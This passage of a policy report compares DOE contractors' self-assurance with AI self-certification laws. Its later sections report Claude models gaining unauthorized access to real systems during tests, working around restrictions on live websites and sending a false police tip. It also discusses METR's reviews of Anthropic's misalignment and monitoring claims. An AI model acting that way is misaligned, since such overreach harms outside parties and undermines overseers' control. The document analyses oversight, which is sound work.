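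Contractors can still lose money when things go wrong. N3B earned 77 percent of its available fee in fiscal year 2023, the year of the training breakdown, leaving about $4 million unearned, according to DOE's *EM Awards Los Alamos Contractor 77 Percent of Available Fee* (2023). It earned 79 percent the next year, according to Exchange Monitor's *EM contractors at WIPP, Los Alamos earn most of ’24 fee* (2024), and 95 percent in fiscal year 2025, based on figures published by DOE (2025). The breakdown may well have cost N3B some of its 2023 fee. But DOE did not connect the loss to assurance in the fee documents, and it praised N3B that year for greater participation in its assurance system, while N3B's own reviewers were finding the system immature.

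DOE's *Fee Determination Scorecard* for fiscal year 2025 rated the Idaho contractor "Excellent" and awarded it 96 percent of its fee. The fiscal year included the July stand-down and the last months of the period in which the 15 radiological events occurred, but DOE mentioned neither the events nor the stand-down. The contractor lost about $28,000 of its fee for program management and about $627,000 for a single item, the installation of a reboiler.

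DOE could defend that result because the radiological events were individually minor, the contractor reported them, and punishing it might have discouraged future reports. But if that was the reasoning, DOE did not record it, and a manager comparing the two losses would conclude that the reboiler mattered more.

### Why paying for good numbers can make reporting worse

Attaching more money to assurance metrics could give contractors a reason to understate the significance of issues. Suppose DOE offered a contractor $500,000 for finishing the year with no more than ten high-significance issues, and in November a manager had to grade what could be the eleventh. Grading it as minor would keep the count at ten and spare the contractor a cause analysis, while repairing the fault would not change the count.

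EM officials told GAO that contractors have an interest in presenting favorable metrics and may filter out unfavorable ones. Officials at one field office had seen one contractor grade issues lower than they thought right and another grade them too high, which they considered a waste of effort. The errors therefore do not always favor the contractor.

A contractor paid for the number of assessments it completes can do many easy ones. One field office accepted fewer assessments from its contractor, with a focus on their quality.

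A better approach would tie payment to whether DOE can trust the information, even when it is unwelcome. EM's contracts already contain clauses that let DOE withhold payment if a flaw in a business system, such as accounting, materially affects its ability to rely on what the system produces. GAO offered these clauses as one possible model. Under a similar clause for assurance systems, a contractor could lose money if federal staff found serious issues that it had left out or graded too low, but not for logging a serious issue and grading it properly. DOE would need a fair way to settle honest disagreements about grades, and enough staff to recheck a sample.

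### Estimating how much a contractor finds

GAO asked for measurable criteria but did not prescribe any. The following measure is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers. It estimates the share of a contractor's problems that the contractor itself finds, using a method similar to one biologists use to count fish in a lake.

A contractor assesses a group of buildings and finds 120 issues. A federal team inspects the same buildings over the same period, without seeing the contractor's list, and finds 40. Of these, 24 are also on the contractor's list.

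The contractor found 24 of the federal team's 40 issues, or 60 percent. If those 40 are a fair sample of everything wrong in the buildings, the contractor probably found about 60 percent of the total too. Since its 120 issues make up 60 percent, the estimated total is:

120 × 40 / 24 = 200

Together, the two teams found 136 distinct issues, so about 64 remain that neither found. The contractor's log alone isn't enough to make that estimate, even if it looks complete.

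The method assumes that an issue the federal team finds is no more likely than any other to be on the contractor's list. But some problems are easy for everyone to see. A blocked fire exit will probably be on both lists, while a mistake in a ventilation calculation may be on neither. The easy problems increase the overlap, which makes the contractor look better than it is.

Suppose the buildings contain 280 issues, of which 80 are easy to find and 200 are hard. The contractor finds all 80 easy ones and 40 of the hard ones, for a total of 120. The federal team finds 20 easy ones and 20 hard ones. All 20 of its easy issues are on the contractor's list, along with 4 of its hard ones, so the overlap is again 24. The formula still gives a total of 200 and a detection rate of 60 percent, but the contractor has found only 43 percent of the issues and missed 160, all of them hard to find.

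DOE could reduce this error by calculating the rate separately for each kind of problem, or by sending specialists who search differently from the contractor's staff. But if it sent them only to places the contractor had neglected, the overlap would be too small and the contractor would look worse than it was. The estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only 40 issues. Even if they were a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 74 percent.

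A detection rate also counts a missing label the same as a failed alarm, and it doesn't measure whether the contractor fixes what it finds. The Idaho contractor could have had a high detection rate while its corrections were failing. DOE would need to pair the rate with a check on closed issues, like the Hanford contractor's check of its 33 closed issues.

### Four recommendations and DOE's timetable

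GAO recommended that EM:

- define what makes an assurance system effective and evaluate systems against specific, measurable criteria;
- document how it will use information from these systems to adjust its oversight, with standard terms and metrics;
- carry out scheduled assessments of its field offices, including how they oversee assurance systems;
- set clear expectations for assurance in its contracts, with consequences for missing them.

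DOE agreed with all four recommendations in a letter of August 3, 2026, which GAO published with the audit. EM plans to develop the evaluation process and the rules for using assurance information during 2026 and put both into effect by the end of 2027. Headquarters will then assess the field offices by the end of 2028. GAO lists all four recommendations as open.

DOE made the Safety Board a similar promise in 2023, but in January 2026 EM headquarters officials knew of no concrete steps to keep it. The new commitment improves on that promise by including deadlines, but it is slightly narrower than GAO's recommendation. EM promised "specific evaluation criteria" without saying that the criteria would be measurable or that EM would define effectiveness.

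The deadlines are also in an awkward order. EM intends to finish reviewing its contracts for clear expectations and consequences by December 31, 2026, a year before its deadline for putting the evaluation criteria into use. Unless it revisits the contracts later, it will decide the consequences for a poor assurance system before its field offices start using common criteria to identify one.

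## Rules and proposals that let AI developers certify their own compliance

Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have a problem like DOE's, because the companies that build the most advanced systems know far more about them than any government does. Most current and upcoming rules rely at least partly on self-certification, in which a developer declares its own compliance without anyone else having to check first. Some newer rules add a regulator or an auditor, and a bill in Congress would go further than any of them.

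### Internal control under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses who should get a loan. The requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight, among other things. Under Article 43, most providers (the Act's term for developers) check their own compliance.

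Annex VI describes this procedure, called internal control. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets them too. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark found on many European products.

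Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may assess their own compliance only if they have followed official EU standards. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organization authorized by a government, must assess the system. AI inside a medical device or a machine goes through the checks in existing product safety law, which often involve an outside body.

A provider can also decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning but then avoids the whole assessment, much as a DOE contractor avoids a cause analysis by giving an issue a low grade.

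National authorities can demand the documentation and training data later. A provider that misleads them risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for breaching its main duties under the Act is €15 million or 3 percent.

Providers do not have to do any of this yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

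### California's SB 53

Under California's SB 53, the largest developers write much of the standard they check themselves against. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and its main duties have applied since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

California's SB 53 covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires each large developer to publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or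 serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). California does not define an unacceptable level of danger or specify which tests to run. A developer may change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

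Large developers must also report:

- publicly, when they release a new model, on their assessments of its catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part;
- confidentially, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, on any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose;
- to the same office, on any "critical safety incident", within 15 days.

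If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

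The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A false statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. Smaller frontier developers also must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

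Two hypothetical developers illustrate what this arrangement can and can't catch. Developer A promises in its framework to run ten tests of whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It then falls behind schedule, releases a model after six tests, and announces that it followed its framework. Developer B promises only those six tests, runs them all, and truthfully announces that it followed its framework.

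Developer A has broken the law at least twice, but nobody outside the company is responsible for finding out. The attorney general would probably need a tip from an employee, and SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a violation. Developer B has kept its promise, although its model may be just as dangerous. A developer can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less. Publishing the frameworks is supposed to discourage this, since researchers and rivals can see that one has ten tests and another has six.

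SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so readers may not see everything. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years, but the law does not require any official to routinely compare the two versions.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The California Legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030. According to a California Assembly analysis, late changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption, and moved assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential summaries.

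Federal consumer protection officials may also hold developers accountable for what they say about safety. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent AI security incidents. A subpoena lets a regulator see internal evidence, but only after it has a reason to investigate.

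### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The first version required outside evaluation, but legislators removed this requirement after opposition that CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls fierce in *Toward a Federal Framework*, its comparison of frontier AI rules. Under the final version, as in California, developers don't have to use outside evaluators and only have to disclose whether they did.

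*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI laboratories from the AI evaluation group METR, describes the two laws as otherwise similar. New York requires more detail in the framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

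The main addition is an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that is to assess large developers and publish annual reports. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office when she signed the act in December 2025. It could become a real check if its staff can read a framework critically and ask for what is missing, but if it mostly collects filings, New York will have little more outside checking than California.

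### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU treats the most powerful general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Its safety duties for these models start at 10²⁵ computing operations used in training, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Developers can meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

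A signatory still writes its own safety framework, but it must give the AI Office that framework and a report on each model. It must also have qualified independent evaluators assess a new model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer chooses the evaluators and should give them enough access to do the work, possibly including a version of the model with few safeguards. The code recommends at least 20 business days for testing before release. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The reports must include a root cause analysis.

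Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment expanded the office's enforcement role.

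Both developers would be at some risk, but only if someone at the AI Office looked at their work. An official who compared developer A's framework with its model report could notice the four missing tests, or ask for results that don't exist. The office can also question whether developer B's six tests are enough to meet the Act's duties.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers do not need a framework or an audit until January 1, 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's thresholds match California's.

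The developer hires the auditor and pays for the annual audit. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These financial rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

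The auditor examines the developer's compliance with the law's framework requirements and its internal controls and governance. The signed report must describe any material deviations, the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

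A competent auditor would probably catch developer A by asking for ten sets of test results, but perhaps not until many months after the release. Developer B would pass, because the auditor checks B's conduct against B's own framework. Illinois can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, including for false statements.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal FRONTIER Act would add a judgment on whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the bill to a broader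 draft called the Great American AI Act.

The FRONTIER Act would place more duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office. Every frontier developer would report on its new models and on safety incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a framework and undergo an annual compliance audit. A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit developers' discretion over the content.

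A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organization. The developer would choose the verifier from those licensed by the under secretary, and would presumably pay it. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

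This verifier could object to developer B's six tests, which an Illinois auditor would have to accept. But it would apply a loose standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether they do, and a developer could look for the more lenient one. The bill would require GAO to report each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

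The developer would publish a redacted version of the annual audit and send it to federal officials and to any state attorneys general who asked to take part. Penalties could reach $1 million per day for each violation and $10 million per day for defying an emergency order. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aim this clause at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, so Illinois's audits might never begin.

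The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the likely shape of AI legislation in the new Congress as unclear. President Trump could also veto a bill he considered too strict.

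| Rule | Who writes the safety standard | Who checks compliance | Who sees the evidence | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, internal control | EU | Developer | Developer; authorities on request | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, for misleading an authority |
| California SB 53 | Developer, on ten set topics | Developer | Developer; public sees redacted documents | $1 million |
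| New York RAISE Act | Developer, in more detail | Developer, with a state office to assess it | Developer; state and public see its filings | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Developer, within the code | Developer, outside evaluators and AI Office | Evaluators and AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, on set topics | Auditor that the developer hires | Auditor; state and public see a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
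| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developer, above a federal minimum | Auditor; licensed verifier for the largest | Verifier sees everything; officials and public see a redacted audit | $1 million per day |

### The case for leaving the checking to developers

Few of the leading developers now argue publicly for self-certification alone. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act. In September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits their companies to independent external auditors as well as internal controls. But the accord is voluntary, and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the administration as favoring self-policing over new regulation. In practice, the dispute is over how much outside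 reviewers should be able to see and what they should be able to stop.

The most persuasive argument for self-certification is the one from expertise. In a critique of the federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June, Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the most worrying dangers, such as losing control of a model. If a legislature prescribed detailed tests today, it might choose the wrong ones and be slow to replace them, while a developer can revise its framework in weeks. This is a good reason to let developers write much of the framework, but not a reason to make them the only ones who check whether they followed it.

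Developers also worry about delay. OpenAI's blueprint would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues for light-touch rules that address core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Testing before release can delay a product, but an annual audit like Illinois's need not, because the auditor comes on a schedule and the developer doesn't wait for approval.

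Developers have serious reasons for secrecy. A full account of how a model performed on biological weapons tests could help someone build such a weapon, and stolen weights would let a rival or a criminal run the model without its safeguards. OpenAI's blueprint therefore allows redactions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information. These are reasons to keep evidence out of public documents. A regulator or an auditor could still read it under secure conditions, though each additional reader adds some risk of a leak.

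There may also be too few people qualified to do the audits. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, strongly favors outside checking but concedes that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists. An unqualified auditor could be worse than none if the public took its approval seriously. But firms have little reason to train auditors until somebody requires audits. California created systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors in September 2026, and Illinois's wait until 2028 gives the market some time to grow.

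Audits could also favor companies that are already large. Khan compares the audit and evaluation requirements in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would reduce this problem by exempting most smaller companies from the most expensive duties.

Much of the industry's lobbying is about a different question, whether states may set rules at all. In late November the trade group CCIA was still pressing for a single national rulebook, after technology companies lost fights over this in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). One rulebook would save developers work whether or not it required audits.

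### The case for minimum standards and independent assurance

ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which establishes whether a developer followed its framework, from adequacy assurance, which establishes whether the framework was good enough. A single audit can easily blur the two. Developer A fails on compliance, while developer B may fail only on adequacy. ARI would eventually let private verifiers help with compliance, but it would never let them decide adequacy, because that means deciding how much risk the public should bear. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal minimum would settle part of the adequacy question, and a private verifier would judge the rest.

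ARI's plan would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards and update them regularly, based partly on developers' own research. The technical rules could loosen as the science improved, but the margin of safety could not shrink. This is meant to stop developers from weakening their commitments whenever they become inconvenient.

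At first, government examiners would do all the checking, by testing models and inspecting how developers work. ARI wants both because each can expose problems the other misses. A test might show that a model had crossed a danger threshold without the developer responding, and an inspection might show that the developer never ran a test it had promised. If enough qualified verifiers appeared, each developer would be examined twice for each kind of risk, once by the government and once by a verifier of its choice. Later, a second verifier, assigned by the government, could take over much of the government's share of the work.

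Developers would pay for the verifiers' work through a fund that the regulator runs, so no verifier would depend on a client for payment. ARI would also cap the share of revenue a verifier could earn from one developer, rotate examiners, and restrict their moves into jobs at the companies they examine. If two examinations of the same developer differed markedly, the regulator would investigate. These safeguards go well beyond Illinois's rules on financial interests, although a verifier would still know that the developer could choose a different verifier next time.

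Khan also notes that in audits like the one OpenAI proposes, nobody checks whether the developer's report is complete or its redactions are justified. The developer writes both the framework and the report and decides what to redact, while the auditor tests only whether the developer followed the framework. Khan proposes specifying what each report must contain, filing an unredacted copy with a regulator, and appointing someone to settle disputes over what stays secret. These changes would answer most of the secrecy objection with modest added burden.

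Khan also doubts that the country needs a new private auditing industry for roughly five frontier developers, since government assessors might be faster and more independent. The disadvantage is that assessments would then depend entirely on government staff. ARI accepts this dependence for the early years and asks for dedicated money and hiring powers, but an agency can lose its experts quickly, as DOE's cleanup office did in 2025. ARI also expects that government examiners could not keep up with every developer and kind of risk as the industry grew.

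Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would give the government more power. Khan describes it as a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which officials could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Test results would therefore have immediate consequences, whereas under OpenAI's plan a developer could release a model that CAISI thought dangerous and face the consequences later, if at all. Mistaken results would also do much more harm, which matters while the testing methods are still immature.

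The order in which Congress acts could matter as much as the design. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before the federal standards, tests and assessors were ready, the state rules would be gone with no working replacement. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines for its main regulations would shorten such a gap, but regulators often miss deadlines like these, and licensing a verifier doesn't make it competent. ARI instead proposes letting a developer satisfy a state requirement through federal compliance only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. Illinois already has a provision of this kind, which accepts a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits.

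## Where AI self-certification shares the weaknesses found at DOE

Illinois, the EU and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all want outsiders to check some of what AI developers say about themselves. DOE has had outside checks for decades, so its record can help predict where such an arrangement will go wrong. The steps are much the same in both fields: someone sets the standard, the company looks for problems, grades them and reports some to an overseer, outsiders recheck some of the work, and the company should face a penalty for a bad result.

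The AI proposals mostly borrow their oversight models from other industries. ARI bases its government examiners on the Federal Reserve's supervision of large banks, and its control of private verifiers on the board that inspects company auditors. It mentions a national laboratory only as an example of an employer with special hiring and pay powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared outside evaluators to bank supervisors. Any parallel with DOE is therefore an inference from two separate records. The AI record is also short, and much of it comes from Anthropic.

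### What DOE has and an AI regulator lacks

DOE owns the laboratory, writes the contract, sets the fee, keeps staff on site and can inspect more often without asking a court or a legislature. An AI regulator usually deals with a private company that works in its own buildings with its own money. The EU's AI Office comes closest to DOE's position because it can demand documents and test models, but it doesn't pay the developer a fee that it could cut.

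DOE missed serious problems despite these advantages, so an AI regulator without them will probably learn even less by default. But a regulator such as a state attorney general has less of a conflict of interest, because it isn't responsible for delivering a model, while DOE's field officials are responsible for costs and deadlines as well as safety. A government that buys AI systems or wants to stay ahead of a rival country has a conflict more like DOE's, but it can at least assign the safety checks to different people.

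Some incentives to look for faults also apply to developers but not to laboratory contractors. The government pays for much of a stoppage at a laboratory, but a developer pays for its own, and after a public failure it may lose customers, face lawsuits and have to explain itself to investors. These pressures are strongest for faults that customers notice, such as an agent that deletes their files. They are weaker for rare catastrophes, because the damage could exceed the value of everything the company owns and would mostly harm people who never bought its product.

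Lawsuits and investors can also discourage AI companies from being candid. A plaintiff can use an honest record of incidents, and bad news can lower the share price. A DOE contractor worried about its award fee has a similar reason to keep quiet, but usually has much less money at stake.

AI systems also change faster than nuclear facilities. If a DOE inspector misses a faulty fan this year, the same fan may still be there at the next inspection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, two months before the review came out.

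### Deciding what is good enough

At DOE's cleanup sites, two of three field offices declared their contractor's assurance system effective without defining "effective." The state AI laws leave a similar gap because developers choose most of their own danger thresholds. The same problem is likely to recur under those laws. It is less likely under the EU's rules or the FRONTIER Act, where officials could object to a weak framework.

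A developer can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes, but a reader comparing its last two reports has to work out whether differences between them reflect a change in the risk or in the thresholds.

Even with a threshold in place, people may not be able to tell whether a model has crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is of little use if a well-informed outsider still can't tell months later whether it was crossed.

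Governments can also be vague about their criteria. According to ARI, the Trump administration has regularly prevented the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, a developer can't learn much from a refusal, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials treated similar models alike.

### Whether developers find their own problems

DOE contractors found about 80 percent or more of their logged issues themselves, but that figure excludes issues nobody logged. AI developers' records will have the same gap. California requires developers to describe how they will identify safety incidents but sets no standard for how thoroughly they must look.

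Anthropic's recent incidents give some idea of how well a developer can search its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems while taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet.

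Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have been online, and on July 30 it disclosed the three incidents it found. It had used an AI agent for the search to save time, and the agent missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for the outside review exposed the error before METR began reading.

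Anthropic then ran a much wider search. An automated filter checked roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is limited evidence that the search is reliable. A search with a 47 percent chance of catching any given incident would catch all four about one time in twenty. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like, so finding them does little to show how well the search would catch an unfamiliar kind of incident.

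An outside examiner could test the search by reviewing a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the filter discarded. If those contained 100 incidents, the sample would need about 14 million transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. No human team could read that many, but an AI model could, since Claude had just reviewed 9.2 million. A model from another company would be preferable because Claude might repeat its own mistakes. DOE has no comparable record of everything that happens in its laboratories, so AI developers could be easier to check than DOE contractors in this respect.

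*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published in October, describes Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

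In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing something embarrassing and for cutting off the access that made it possible. Two months is still a poor result for detection. Anthropic's September statement that it had found nothing else as severe as the four intrusions may still be true, because a false tip is less serious than breaking into computers. But a search for intrusions could easily miss a model filling in an ordinary web form.

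The disclosure laws would probably not have helped. California's 15-day deadline starts the day the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that is slow to detect one doesn't miss the deadline. A false tip that hurt nobody also almost certainly falls outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. This resembles the broken detection feature at Y-12, though the two failures may have had different causes.

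### How serious an incident looks at first

Six of the nine DOE contractors that EA reviewed had graded some issues as less serious than they were, often because they considered only the harm done. California's legislature wrote much the same mistake into its AI law. If a developer lost control of a model for a day and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report that as loss of control, even though a similar incident might hurt someone.

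Developers also classify their own problems. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about a letter to Congress in which the company blamed the intrusions on the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked this back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

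The label determines what people investigate next. Someone who sees a misconfiguration will repair the network settings, but someone who suspects misalignment will also ask why Claude continued after there were signs that the target was real. Anthropic examined the incidents as an alignment question in September. A less forthcoming developer could have fixed the settings and closed the case, much as a DOE contractor can recalibrate one alarm without checking the others.

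### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

The closest AI counterpart to an outside recheck at DOE is METR's review, published on October 20, 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

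Anthropic based the claim on several smaller ones. It argued that its models probably had no strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it had not noticed was very unlikely. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from some of the remaining problems. It still raised its overall risk estimate from "very low" in February to "low".

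METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine its reasoning but not recheck the transcripts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

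In the terms of NNSA's three-part test, METR agreed that the hazard was low without agreeing that the assurance system was mature. Its agreement should therefore carry less weight each time Anthropic trains a more capable model, unless the company's methods also improve.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound security reasons for withholding them, but the public report made its monitoring look better than it was, and only someone who had seen the internal report could know that. DOE's cleanup headquarters likewise missed problems that its field offices knew about.

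In a review published in May, METR (2026) had found a smaller error in Anthropic's February report, which counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

These reviews still fall well short of EA's work at DOE, where specialists rechecked individual issues and found that contractors had mishandled 26 percent of them. The October reviewers judged an argument, which is closer to the Safety Board's review of DOE's procedures. Neither METR's agreement nor its criticism provides an error rate for Anthropic's handling of incidents.

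### More access and more redaction

On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors, along with company hardware and office space. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), Anthropic has no veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. It can still redact material, as it did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

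The terms of METR's evaluations varied considerably over the autumn. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, and its evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview.

| Date in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 1 | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of its own | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
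| October 20 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| November 5 | Extensive non-public data | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

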